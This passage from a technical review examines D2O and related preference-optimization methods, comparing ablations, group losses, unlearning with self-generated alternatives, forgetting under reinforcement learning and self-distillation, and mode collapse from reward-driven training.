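| DPO on all 297,394 human pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% | 37.76 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% | 38.66 |

D2O had the lowest harmfulness and the highest win rate, beating even DPO trained on 21 times as many human pairs. Its helpfulness score fell by 1.31, slightly less than DPO's.

The win rates don't count ties, so a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model got worse. D2O without moral instructions won 21.8% of its comparisons with Alpaca, tied 58.4% and lost 19.8%. Gradient ascent's 20.1% win rate may likewise mean that the model had barely changed.

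Two college students also rated answers to 200 test prompts without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated D2O the most harmless of the three models compared, and its answers about as helpful as those of DPO trained on the full dataset. For example, when a user asked what would be easy to steal from a large store, Alpaca and a DPO model listed products, while D2O suggested borrowing or renting.

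The human ratings matter because the automatic scores are not very independent of the training data. The harmfulness model was trained on the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, which also determined which responses D2O trained against. According to the paper's appendix, the general reward model's training data included this dataset too. A second general reward model, ArmoRM, gave D2O a score of 2.24, clearly above Alpaca's 2.08 but not above the 2.25 of the best DPO model, which was trained on the full dataset.

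### Removing one ingredient at a time

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | General reward | Wins over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 1.36 | −11.86 | −2.77 | – |
| Full D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 | 61.8% |
| No refreshing of samples | −4.21 | −13.12 | −1.39 | 61.8% |
| Eleven comparisons scored separately | −3.39 | −13.39 | −1.40 | 58.7% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same data | −2.97 | −11.88 | −1.91 | 52.4% |
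| No self-generated samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | −2.03 | 34.3% |
| No moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | −2.68 | 21.8% |

**Instructions.** Full D2O lowered harmfulness by 5.63 points, but D2O without the instructions lowered it by only 0.27. Using plain samples gave worse results than using no samples on every measure except helpfulness, and the model ended up close to where it had started. This is what one would expect if samples from the starting model, Alpaca, work as anchors and preserve all of its behaviour, including its harmful responses to these prompts.

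**Positive examples.** Without self-generated samples, D2O reduces to NPO. It then scored about the same as DPO trained on human pairs with the same rejected responses, so the human-preferred responses apparently contributed very little. This supports Duan and colleagues' complaint about the quality of those responses. Replacing them with self-generated responses improved ordinary DPO's harmfulness score from −1.02 to −2.97 and raised its win rate from 32.4% to 52.4%. D2O also beat DPO on harmfulness with a single sample per prompt, when there is nothing to average, although its helpfulness was then considerably worse.

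Duan and colleagues also argue that human labels on the rejected side are especially valuable. When GPT-3.5 labelled pairs of Alpaca's answers, DPO reached a harmfulness of only −0.73, compared with −2.97 when it used human rejections and instructed samples. But Alpaca apparently wrote the GPT-labelled pairs without moral instructions, so the preferred responses differed too, and the comparison cannot show how much the human labels contributed. The model trained on GPT-3.5's labels was also more helpful than Alpaca, at −10.43.

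**Averaging.** Full D2O beat ordinary DPO on the same data by 1.30 points on harmfulness and 9.4 percentage points on win rate. This probably overstates the benefit of averaging, because a run that scored the eleven comparisons separately differed from ordinary DPO by 0.42 on harmfulness and 1.51 on helpfulness, even though both used the same pairs and the same pairwise loss. Something other than the loss must have caused those differences, perhaps the grouping of examples or the number of passes over the data.

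Compared with the separately scored version, which is the fairer baseline, averaging improved the harmfulness score by 0.88 points, the win rate by 3.1 percentage points and the general reward by only 0.03. The margin of error for the difference in win rates would be about 3.4 percentage points if GPT-4 judged all 1,582 test prompts and the two sets of verdicts were independent.

The baseline's published scores for harmfulness, helpfulness and general reward are identical to those in another table for a D2O run that updates both reference models. One of the two rows may be a copying error. If so, the comparison with ordinary DPO would be the only test of averaging.

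**Refreshing.** New samples changed harmfulness by 0.06 points and the win rate by 0.02 percentage points. Sampling every 32 steps instead of at growing intervals gave a harmfulness of −4.20 and a win rate of 59.7%. Neither schedule replaced many stored samples, so these runs provide little evidence about training mostly on new ones. However, harmfulness fell by 4.9 points in the first quarter of training, or about 110 steps. The model generated no new samples until the 200-step warm-up ended, so most of the improvement came before it generated any.

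Adding self-generated responses as anchors late in training did not work. In one run, the first 200 steps only lowered the probability of rejected responses, with no weight to slow the decrease, and the anchors were added afterwards. Although more than 200 steps remained, harmfulness ended at −0.54 and the win rate at 32.2%. The anchors may have helped so little because at least some of them came from a model that the first stage had already changed.

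**Number of samples.** With few samples per prompt, D2O made the model less harmful but also much less helpful. Harmlessness and helpfulness both improved with more samples and were best at nine, although the main experiments used eleven. Without the moral instructions, helpfulness also rose with the number of samples, but harmlessness fell and was lowest at five.

### Little sign of a collapse to prevent

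Duan and colleagues say that gradient ascent suffered catastrophic unlearning in their experiment, but the scores show that the model hardly changed. It scored 38.63 on MMLU, compared with Alpaca's 38.61, and its harmfulness and both general rewards stayed close to Alpaca's. The method also included an anchor, a counterbalancing gradient from TruthfulQA, which is a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions.

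D2O without samples had no such support, but the ablation does not include its MMLU score. It had a higher general reward than Alpaca and more wins than DPO on human pairs, which would be surprising if it often produced gibberish. Its helpfulness was 0.32 lower than full D2O's. These results show that instructed samples improved the answers, but they provide almost no direct evidence that the samples prevented collapse. Collapse may never have been likely, because training used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one pass over the data.

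The largest fall in MMLU, to 27.03, came from fine-tuning on the self-generated responses that D2O used as anchors. That score is barely better than guessing. A model can therefore lose general knowledge while learning to imitate its own output, but the samples may not be the cause, because the fine-tuning used a learning rate 100 times as high as D2O's and made three passes over the data.

### Phi-3-mini and Qwen2-1.5B

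The same experiment on two smaller models gave very different results.

| Training | Qwen2-1.5B: harmfulness | Qwen2-1.5B: wins | Phi-3-mini: harmfulness | Phi-3-mini: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | – | −14.93 | – |
| DPO on human pairs | 4.30 | 15.3% | −14.64 | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated responses | −0.71 | 32.0% | −15.50 | 6.5% |
| D2O | −3.81 | 38.3% | −15.13 | 4.9% |

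D2O improved Qwen2-1.5B even more than it improved Alpaca. Harmfulness fell by 9.42 points, while helpfulness fell only from −1.18 to −1.47 and the MMLU score stayed about the same. The MMLU score of 38.53 reported for IPO on this model is probably another copying error, because it is identical to IPO's score on Alpaca. If correct, it would be a drop from 51.86, and the only large drop in ability from training with a preference loss.

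Phi-3-mini had already been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and D2O changed it little. Fine-tuning it on its own instructed responses beat D2O on harmfulness, helpfulness, scores from both general reward models, and win rate. When a model already behaves well, training it to make rejected responses less likely may add no benefit beyond fine-tuning on good examples.

Better anchors helped Phi-3-mini. Duan and colleagues had the model correct its own samples and used GPT-4o to filter them. D2O's helpfulness score then rose from −2.16 to 0.78, and harmfulness fell slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35. The filtering requires an outside judge, which the original method avoids.

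Fine-tuning Phi-3-mini on the human-preferred responses made it much more harmful, raising its harmfulness score from −14.93 to 0.96. In the Alpaca experiment, D2O closed only about a third of the gap between Alpaca's initial harmfulness score and Phi-3-mini's score before fine-tuning.

### How far small differences can be trusted

The tables give single values without error bars, and some of D2O's other results suggest that scores vary considerably between runs. With the weight on the rejected response (α) fixed at 0.1, harmfulness was −6.22 when the weight on the samples (β) was 0.05 and −4.27 when β was 0.1. The table lists +6.16 for β = 0.15, but the minus sign is almost certainly missing, because according to the text, moving β in either direction from 0.1 reduced harmfulness.

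With β at 0.15, harmfulness was −2.26 for α = 0.05 and −2.25 for α = 0.15, but −6.16 for the value in between. Even with the sign corrected, there is no obvious reason for the middle value to be the worst. Duan and colleagues chose their main setting because it had the best general reward, but it was not the least harmful one.

An experiment with moving reference models supports the same conclusion. Every 100 steps, the team updated the reference model for the rejected response as a running average with a coefficient of 0.992. If that means keeping 99.2% of the old model each time, four updates would move the reference only about 3% of the way towards the policy. Yet harmfulness rose from −4.27 to −3.90, and helpfulness improved from −13.17 to −12.43. If such a small change can shift the scores this much, the 0.88 points credited to averaging could easily be noise, although the 5.36 points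 lost without the instructions are too large to be noise.

### An independent test of averaging

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares losses over groups of responses under the same conditions. The Margin loss averages the rewards of the preferred responses and those of the rejected responses before comparing them, as D2O does for its samples. The All-Pairs loss applies the DPO loss to every pair of a preferred and a rejected response and averages the results.

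Sixteen models wrote candidate responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring responses formed the preferred group and the lowest-scoring ones the rejected group. Each group had eight responses for the two smaller models and four for the largest. Every run in the table also had a term that directly raises the likelihood of the preferred responses. The scores in the table are averages over tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

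| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| DPO, one random pair per prompt | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best response against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Groups, rewards averaged | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| Groups, every pair scored | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

On the two Olmo models, group losses beat DPO on random pairs by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Much of that advantage disappeared when DPO used the best and worst responses instead, and on the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO on this single pair beat the averaged loss. On Gemma, no group loss beat random pairs on the overall average, although all were slightly ahead in mathematics. Leng and colleagues' claim that groups consistently do better is therefore too strong.

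Averaging the rewards (Margin) had no clear advantage over scoring pairs (All-Pairs). All-Pairs led by 0.8 and 2.1 points on the Olmo models, and Margin led by 0.2 on Gemma. Margin also led by 1.0 in a separate experiment, in which Qwen3-4B learned mathematics from its own correct and incorrect solutions. The other two group losses scored within a few points of these two.

More responses helped up to a point. For Olmo-3-7B, the All-Pairs score rose from 48.5 with one pair to 50.6 with four responses, 51.7 with eight and 52.0 with sixteen. Margin, which used a different β, scored 43.3, 45.4, 49.8 and 51.2 at the same four settings, so it was still improving at sixteen. *PerPO* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, also found that gains levelled off as samples per prompt rose from 2 to 20. D2O's peak at nine samples fits this pattern.

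The benefit of groups does not depend on averaging rewards. For any group, the All-Pairs gradient $g_{\text{all}}$ is the average of the gradients $g_{\text{pair}}$ that DPO would get from each possible pair. If μ is the expected gradient over all prompts, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - \mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{all}} - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - g_{\text{all}}\|^2$$

The last term is the noise from picking one pair at random, and using the whole group removes it. Duan and colleagues report that D2O's loss curve was smoother than DPO's and attribute this to its distribution-level rewards. But using eleven samples per prompt would make training smoother even if the loss compared each one separately with the rejected response.

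Groups also need more memory, because the program normally keeps the intermediate results for every response until it computes the gradient. Leng and colleagues avoid this by first scoring all the responses without storing those results. From the scores they calculate a coefficient for each response, which measures how strongly the loss depends on that response's reward. They then process the responses one at a time, multiplying each reward's gradient by its fixed coefficient. These products add up to the gradient of the original loss. Memory use barely grows with the size of the group, but the method needs one extra pass through the model. This could reduce D2O's memory use, since each of its prompts has twelve responses.

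### Group losses can collapse too

Leng and colleagues also trained models without the likelihood term. Olmo-3-7B's average score started at 39.0. After 1,139 steps, it had risen to 45.6 with single-pair DPO but fallen to 11.3 with All-Pairs and 2.1 with Margin. The Margin model's average had peaked at 42.2 at step 200, but by step 1,139 the model scored zero on every mathematics test. In all the group runs without the likelihood term, the implicit reward of the preferred responses dropped sharply. Restoring the term largely prevented this.

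This is stronger evidence of collapse than anything in the D2O experiments, and the averaged loss did worst. It doesn't show that D2O would collapse, because the preferred responses here came from many different models, while D2O's came from the model it was training. The losses here also average log-probabilities over tokens, so with β = 2 they keep increasing the margin until it reaches about 2.5 nats per token, compared with about 0.3 for standard DPO. But single-pair DPO did not collapse under the same setting, so something else must have made the group losses more vulnerable. They may have optimized the preference more strongly, since they reached larger margins than random pairs did at the same β.

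The likelihood term was still needed when responses were sampled from the model itself. In the mathematics experiment with Qwen3-4B, several runs without the term improved at first and then collapsed. Even at their best checkpoints, the runs without it scored 46.6, compared with 47.6 for Margin. D2O has no separate likelihood term, and these results suggest that one might be worth adding for longer training.

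### Self-generated alternatives in unlearning

Unlearning experiments test more directly whether self-generated responses prevent gibberish. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat each question with its true answer and asked for a plausible answer with different facts. Their method, AltPO, treats five such alternatives per question as preferred responses and the true answer as the rejected one. It scores each pair separately with the DPO loss and adds ordinary training on the data to be kept.

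They also introduced a measure that earlier work had lacked, in which GPT-4o mini judged whether the model's answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. The table shows results for forgetting 10% of the authors. As in the earlier TOFU experiments, a p-value above 0.05 means the model passes the forgetting test.

| Training on the answers to forget | Forgetting (p-value) | General ability | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
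|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 or 0.52 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| AltPO without the push against true answers | about 0 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Alternatives with gradient ascent | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AltPO with alternatives from another model | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The paper reports two scores for how sensible NPO's answers are, 0.20 in the main comparison and 0.52 in the ablations, and doesn't explain the difference. Both are far below AltPO's score. The same NPO model scored as high on general ability as it did before unlearning, so a broad benchmark can completely miss damage on the prompts where training made responses less likely. MMLU could have missed similar damage in the D2O experiments.

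To forget and still answer sensibly, the model needed both a downward push on the probability of the unwanted answers and alternative answers to learn from. Trained on the alternatives alone, it answered sensibly but did not forget. With gradient ascent instead of the DPO loss, it often gave nonsensical or inconsistent answers despite the alternatives. This fits earlier evidence that anchors such as these alternatives cannot make up for a push that never weakens.

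Alternatives written by a base Llama-2-7B that had never seen the authors worked about as well as those from the model being trained. Generic refusals worked less well, perhaps because they were so unlike the model's usual answers. Whether an alternative plausibly answers the specific question seems to matter more than which model wrote it, although both models here belong to the same family.

Mekala and colleagues also varied the number of alternatives per question. The p-values were 0.06 with one alternative, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. All of them pass the test, and a p-value does not measure how completely a model has forgotten, so the peak at five may mean little. Confidence changed more steadily. The average probability that the model gave its answers about the forgotten authors fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten, so more alternatives kept it from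 becoming sure of a single invented answer.

AltPO has similar ingredients to D2O but uses a pairwise loss, so instructed self-generated responses can protect a model without distribution-level training. Neither Mekala and colleagues nor Leng and colleagues use D2O as a baseline, and Cheng cites D2O's results without retesting them. A useful replication would repeat the separately scored version with several random seeds and check the answers to the training prompts for gibberish.

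## When training on its own responses preserves a model and when it narrows it

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models forget less when they learn from responses they have just generated. Others found that training on self-generated responses can leave a model with a single answer. These findings are compatible because a model can keep its other abilities while its answers to the training prompts become less varied.

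### Learning a new task without losing old ones

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which compares each sampled answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task performance and scores on the unrelated benchmarks. As the models improved at the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

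The proposed explanation is that learning from fresh samples keeps the policy close to the starting model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$ on the new task's prompts. To train many models to convergence, the team also used a small image network, which they trained to tell odd digits from even ones while measuring how much it forgot about images of clothing. In this network, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

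In the image task, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the team could work out which correct labels required the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point by training on either fresh samples or a well-chosen fixed dataset.

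In the toy model, suppose refusals (A) and helpful answers (B) both count as successes. Discarding the failures from the model's own samples leaves 62.5% refusals and 37.5% helpful answers, at a reverse KL of 0.22 from the original model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that no policy that always succeeds is closer to the original. Training on an outside dataset containing only refusals would also make the model always succeed, but at a KL of 0.69.

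They also tested whether the difference came from learning from failures, and found that it came from using fresh samples. On the chemistry task, a method that sampled fresh answers and learned only from the correct ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which contrasts stored correct and incorrect answers, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

### Samples that have gone stale

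Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tested a method much closer to a fixed anchor, in which the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, a program discarded the wrong ones, and the model trained on the rest for two passes.

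The table shows the results of training on MMLU. "Drop" is the average decline in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, and KL is the divergence from the starting model.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B: drop | Llama-3.2-1B: KL | Qwen2.5-1.5B: drop | Qwen2.5-1.5B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the starting model | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
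| Fresh answers, with GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first row is surprising because training on the starting model's own correct answers did more damage here than training on another model's answers. Those correct answers are samples from the policy closest to the starting model that always succeeds, so training on them should have changed the model very little. A likely reason is that the models fitted the particular training texts rather than the distribution behind them. The learning rate was also high, at 10⁻⁴. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the target task less well, even after ten passes.

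Generating new answers at the start of each pass largely solved the problem. On two Qwen models, this matched or exceeded the target accuracy of fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Samples don't have to come from the latest policy, but a single batch from the starting model was not enough.

The table also weakens the KL explanation. For Qwen, training on the starting model's answers produced a third as much KL as training on the larger model's answers, but slightly more forgetting. Across all the runs with these two models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. Chen, Razin and colleagues also found in a simulation that reinforcement learning begins to cause forgetting when the new behaviour is very different from the old. KL is a useful warning sign, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal overstate its link to forgetting when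 they call it an "empirical forgetting law".

### Where the direction of learning comes from

When a model trains on fresh samples of its own responses, all weighted equally, the updates average to zero. In the experiments above, a reward makes the weights unequal and so determines what the model learns, while sampling from the policy limits the changes to responses the model already gives. A fixed anchor affects training because the model has changed since the anchor's responses were sampled. Good results from reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that stored anchors like D2O's preserve a model.

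A teacher can supply the direction instead of a reward. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the teacher is the same model with an expert's answer $c$ added to its prompt. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes a response, and training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The team found that a forward KL at each token of the student's response worked better. They also set the teacher's weights to a moving average of the student's. The method is context distillation on the student's own samples, so the teacher can correct mistakes the student makes.

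Whether this works depends on how good the teacher is and how close it stays to the student. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt. The prompted model's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers. The table compares the two ways of learning from the same answers. "Old" is the average score on six general benchmarks, where the starting model averaged 65.5.

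| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuning: new | Fine-tuning: old | Self-distillation: new | Self-distillation: old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation did better on both measures in every task. A student trained on the teacher's responses instead of its own did worse, so a good teacher does not explain the whole gain. The method took about four times as long as fine-tuning. It also needs a capable model, since with a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Some students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although they had been given no text to refer to.

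A teacher with extra information can also do harm. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to five models that reason at length before answering. The teacher's prompt contained a full worked solution. All five models' average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems fell, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

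Including the solution in the teacher's prompt seems to cause the decline. A small Qwen3 model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8% when the model acted as its own teacher and had the solution in its prompt. With a larger teacher that saw only the problem, the score rose to 39.2%, but it fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw the solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer hurt performance less than giving it the full solution.

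Kaur and colleagues trace the harm to places where several next steps are plausible. Without the solution, a Qwen3-4B teacher had no strong favourite for the next token at about 8% of positions in a typical response, compared with 3.5% when it had the solution. A teacher that has the answer rarely needs to write "wait" or "maybe", so training discourages those words, and the student learns to reconsider less even though it doesn't have the answer. This kind of narrowing affects how a model reasons, even on problems with only one correct answer.

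### Fresh and stored preference pairs

Work in 2024 suggested that fresh samples help a model earn higher rewards mainly when the starting model rarely gives high-reward responses. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied how many responses a model generated before training on them, so that larger batches contained staler samples. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely gave, but freshness hardly mattered when the reward favoured responses of typical length.

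Tajwar and colleagues also tried taking several training steps on each batch. PPO, which limits the effect of stale samples, still worked with eight steps. A method that imitates the best of several samples did better with two steps than with one, but more than two made it worse. They explain that imitating old samples pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them. This pull was a drawback for them because it slowed the search for better responses, but an anchor is meant to provide it.

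Their other main finding was that models learn faster from losses that lower the probability of bad responses than from pure imitation. The later SimPO result indicates that this alone does not reduce forgetting. These studies suggest that D2O's stored samples may be adequate for learning if the instructed model already gives safe answers often. They provide less evidence about whether stored samples preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

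### When the model's own responses are the rejected side

Self-generated responses can also serve as examples of what to avoid. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method, SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers the prompts of a fine-tuning dataset. The next model trains with the DPO loss to prefer the dataset's response $y$ to the model's response $y'$. The reference model is $\pi_t$, and a strength λ takes the place of β.

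At the start of a round, $y'$ is a fresh sample from the policy, so the push against it averages to zero and the first step is, on average, ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset. The rejected responses begin to matter only once the policy has moved away from $\pi_t$. If $\pi_t$ already matches the dataset's distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, then $y$ also behaves like a fresh sample, and the push toward it averages to zero too. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training can stop at this point, and that for a suitable λ it does not stop anywhere else. With a finite dataset, some signal remains because a model can still learn to recognise individual texts.

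Reaching that point is harder than stopping there. If each round trains to its exact optimum, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Each round trained to completion multiplies the gap in log-odds between model and data by 1 − 1/λ. Suppose the dataset contains two answers equally often and the model gives the first 60% of the time. After one round, the first answer's share falls to 50% with λ = 1 and to 55% with λ = 2. With λ = 0.1, it falls to 2.5%, then rises to nearly 100% in the next round. Such rounds converge only if λ is above one half, so smaller values require stopping each round early. Chen, Deng and colleagues recommend raising λ as the model approaches the data.

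The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the same dataset. Over four rounds, its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and later gains approached zero, as the theory predicts. After the second round, the model surpassed one trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. More passes within the first round did not match the second round's results, so refreshing the rejected responses helped.

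The paper calls the preferred responses human data, but the dialogues in this experiment came from OpenAI's models. The results therefore show that a model can learn more from a stronger model's text by contrasting that text with its own responses, but not that a model can improve without outside help.

From the second round on, SPIN also reused the previous round's responses as rejected ones. Adding old samples maintains a training signal, but it moves the stopping point. In the two-answer example, suppose the current model matches the data by giving the first answer 50% of the time, and half the rejected responses come from an older model that gave it 60% of the time. With λ = 1, the next optimum is 45%, so the old rejected samples push the policy past the data. Old samples used as anchors would pull it back.

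### Why rewards concentrate probability

Reinforcement learning can preserve unrelated skills while narrowing the answers it rewards. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how this happens when each outcome has its own logit. With very small steps, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

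where the advantage $a_i$ is an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. If two outcomes have equal positive advantages, the more common one grows faster because the policy samples it more often.

In the toy model, refusals and helpful answers earn a reward of 1, while harmful answers and gibberish earn 0. By the time harmful answers and gibberish have fallen to 1% in total, refusals have risen to 85% and helpful answers have fallen to 14%, despite earning the same reward. Discarding failures and fitting the policy exactly to the remaining responses would have left helpful answers at 37.5%. *RL's Razor* proves that policy gradient finds the closest successful policy, but the theorem assumes that training repeatedly filters responses and refits the policy exactly. Plain gradient steps on separate logits don't do this. The resulting policy still has a reverse KL of only 0.32, less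 than half that of a model that always refuses, so a policy can narrow considerably while its KL stays fairly small.

Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal and whatever the regularisation. If every outcome the policy still produces has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing in expectation, although sampling noise can cause further drift. A KL penalty also changes the optimum, so narrowing then depends on the strength of the penalty.

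Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. Writing $R$ for the sum of all rewards, the logits then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = R\left(\frac{r_i}{R} - p_i\right)$$

This has the same form as the pull of anchors, except that rewards scaled to sum to one replace the snapshot's probabilities. The policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

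Making probabilities proportional to rewards has a drawback when mediocre outcomes are common. If one answer has a reward of 1 and 99 others have rewards of 0.1 each, the best answer gets only 9% of the probability. The correction also relies on counting repeated outcomes among the samples to estimate their probabilities. Long free-form responses almost never repeat, so the correction has no effect on them unless a program can group equivalent ones.

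Narrowing is hard to undo once an answer has become rare, because no reward can reinforce an answer that isn't sampled. Wang, Li and colleagues identify this as a self-reinforcing loop. Their method, Anchored Policy Optimization, raises the probability of tokens that are plausible under the reference model after the policy makes a mistake. Fresh sampling seldom produces rare responses, so it weakens both the push against bad ones and the support for good ones. Stored anchors can still contain answers that the current policy has almost stopped producing.

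### Rewarding agreement with itself

The effect is strongest when the model supplies both the samples and the reward. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on unlabelled problems by rewarding answers that match the majority of its own samples. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much exploration such training needs. Exploration here means any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers.

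In the simplest case, a problem has $n$ possible answers, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees, and a term of strength $c$ pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often. The outcome depends on how $c$ compares with two thresholds, $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. When $c$ is below 0.10, the policy almost always commits to whichever answer was most common at the start. When $c$ is above 0.28, the policy becomes uniform, which prevents collapse by erasing the model's preference for any answer.

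Between the thresholds, whether the model collapses depends on its starting distribution. If one answer starts at 30% and the others split the rest equally, preventing collapse requires a $c$ above 0.23. The required $c$ rises until the leading answer reaches 50%, so exploration works best early. But exploration treats all answers alike, so it cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one.

Small changes to the training code can move the thresholds. In the analysis, an exploration bonus for rare answers in groups of $G$ samples must have a strength above $1/\log(G-1)$, or 0.37 for 16 samples. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and a bonus added after this division must be two to three times as strong. Raising the sampling temperature affects how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does.

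Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct, but it lowered single-sample accuracy compared with training without the bonus. Collapse can thus improve the single-sample accuracy most users would see while removing correct answers that a checker could have found.

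### Training over many generations

Finite sampling can reduce a model's diversity even without rewards. If each generation exactly reproduces the proportions among $n$ responses drawn from the one before, the chance that two random responses differ is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ per generation, on average. With ten responses, 35% of the original diversity is left after ten generations, and eventually only one response remains. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the damage.

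If each training response instead has a 10% chance of coming from the original distribution, average diversity levels off at 63% of its starting value with ten responses per generation, and at 99.5% with a thousand.

Filtering adds a consistent shift to these random losses. If each round is twice as likely to keep a helpful answer as a refusal, the ratio of refusals to helpful answers halves every round. In the toy model it falls from 5:3 to about 1:600 in ten rounds. This may be what the developer wants, but minority views and less common correct methods also become rarer if the filter keeps them less often. If a tenth of each round's candidates come from the original model, refusals always make up at least 5% of the candidates.

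### What separates the outcomes

In the successful cases, the model generated the text, but an outside signal determined what to reinforce. A program checked the answers, an expert's answer guided the teacher, or outside text served as the preferred response. Majority voting has no outside signal, so it can only reinforce answers the model already tends to give. Outside guidance can also be bad, as the worked solutions were for reasoning models.

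The age of the snapshot matters in two ways, because a method can use old samples or an old teacher. Chen, Razin and colleagues' results favour recent samples. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' method, the samples are always fresh, and only the teacher's age varies. Training was stable when the starting model remained the teacher throughout, but the student learned less. When the current student was its own teacher, small random changes compounded until training diverged. A moving average over roughly the last 20 to 100 steps worked best. D2O's frozen samples provide a stable target, but they can't reflect anything the policy learns later.

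Preserving variety also requires outside data or old samples that include the kinds of responses the policy is losing. An original dataset helps preserve only the responses it contains, and filtering may have removed the ones the policy is losing.

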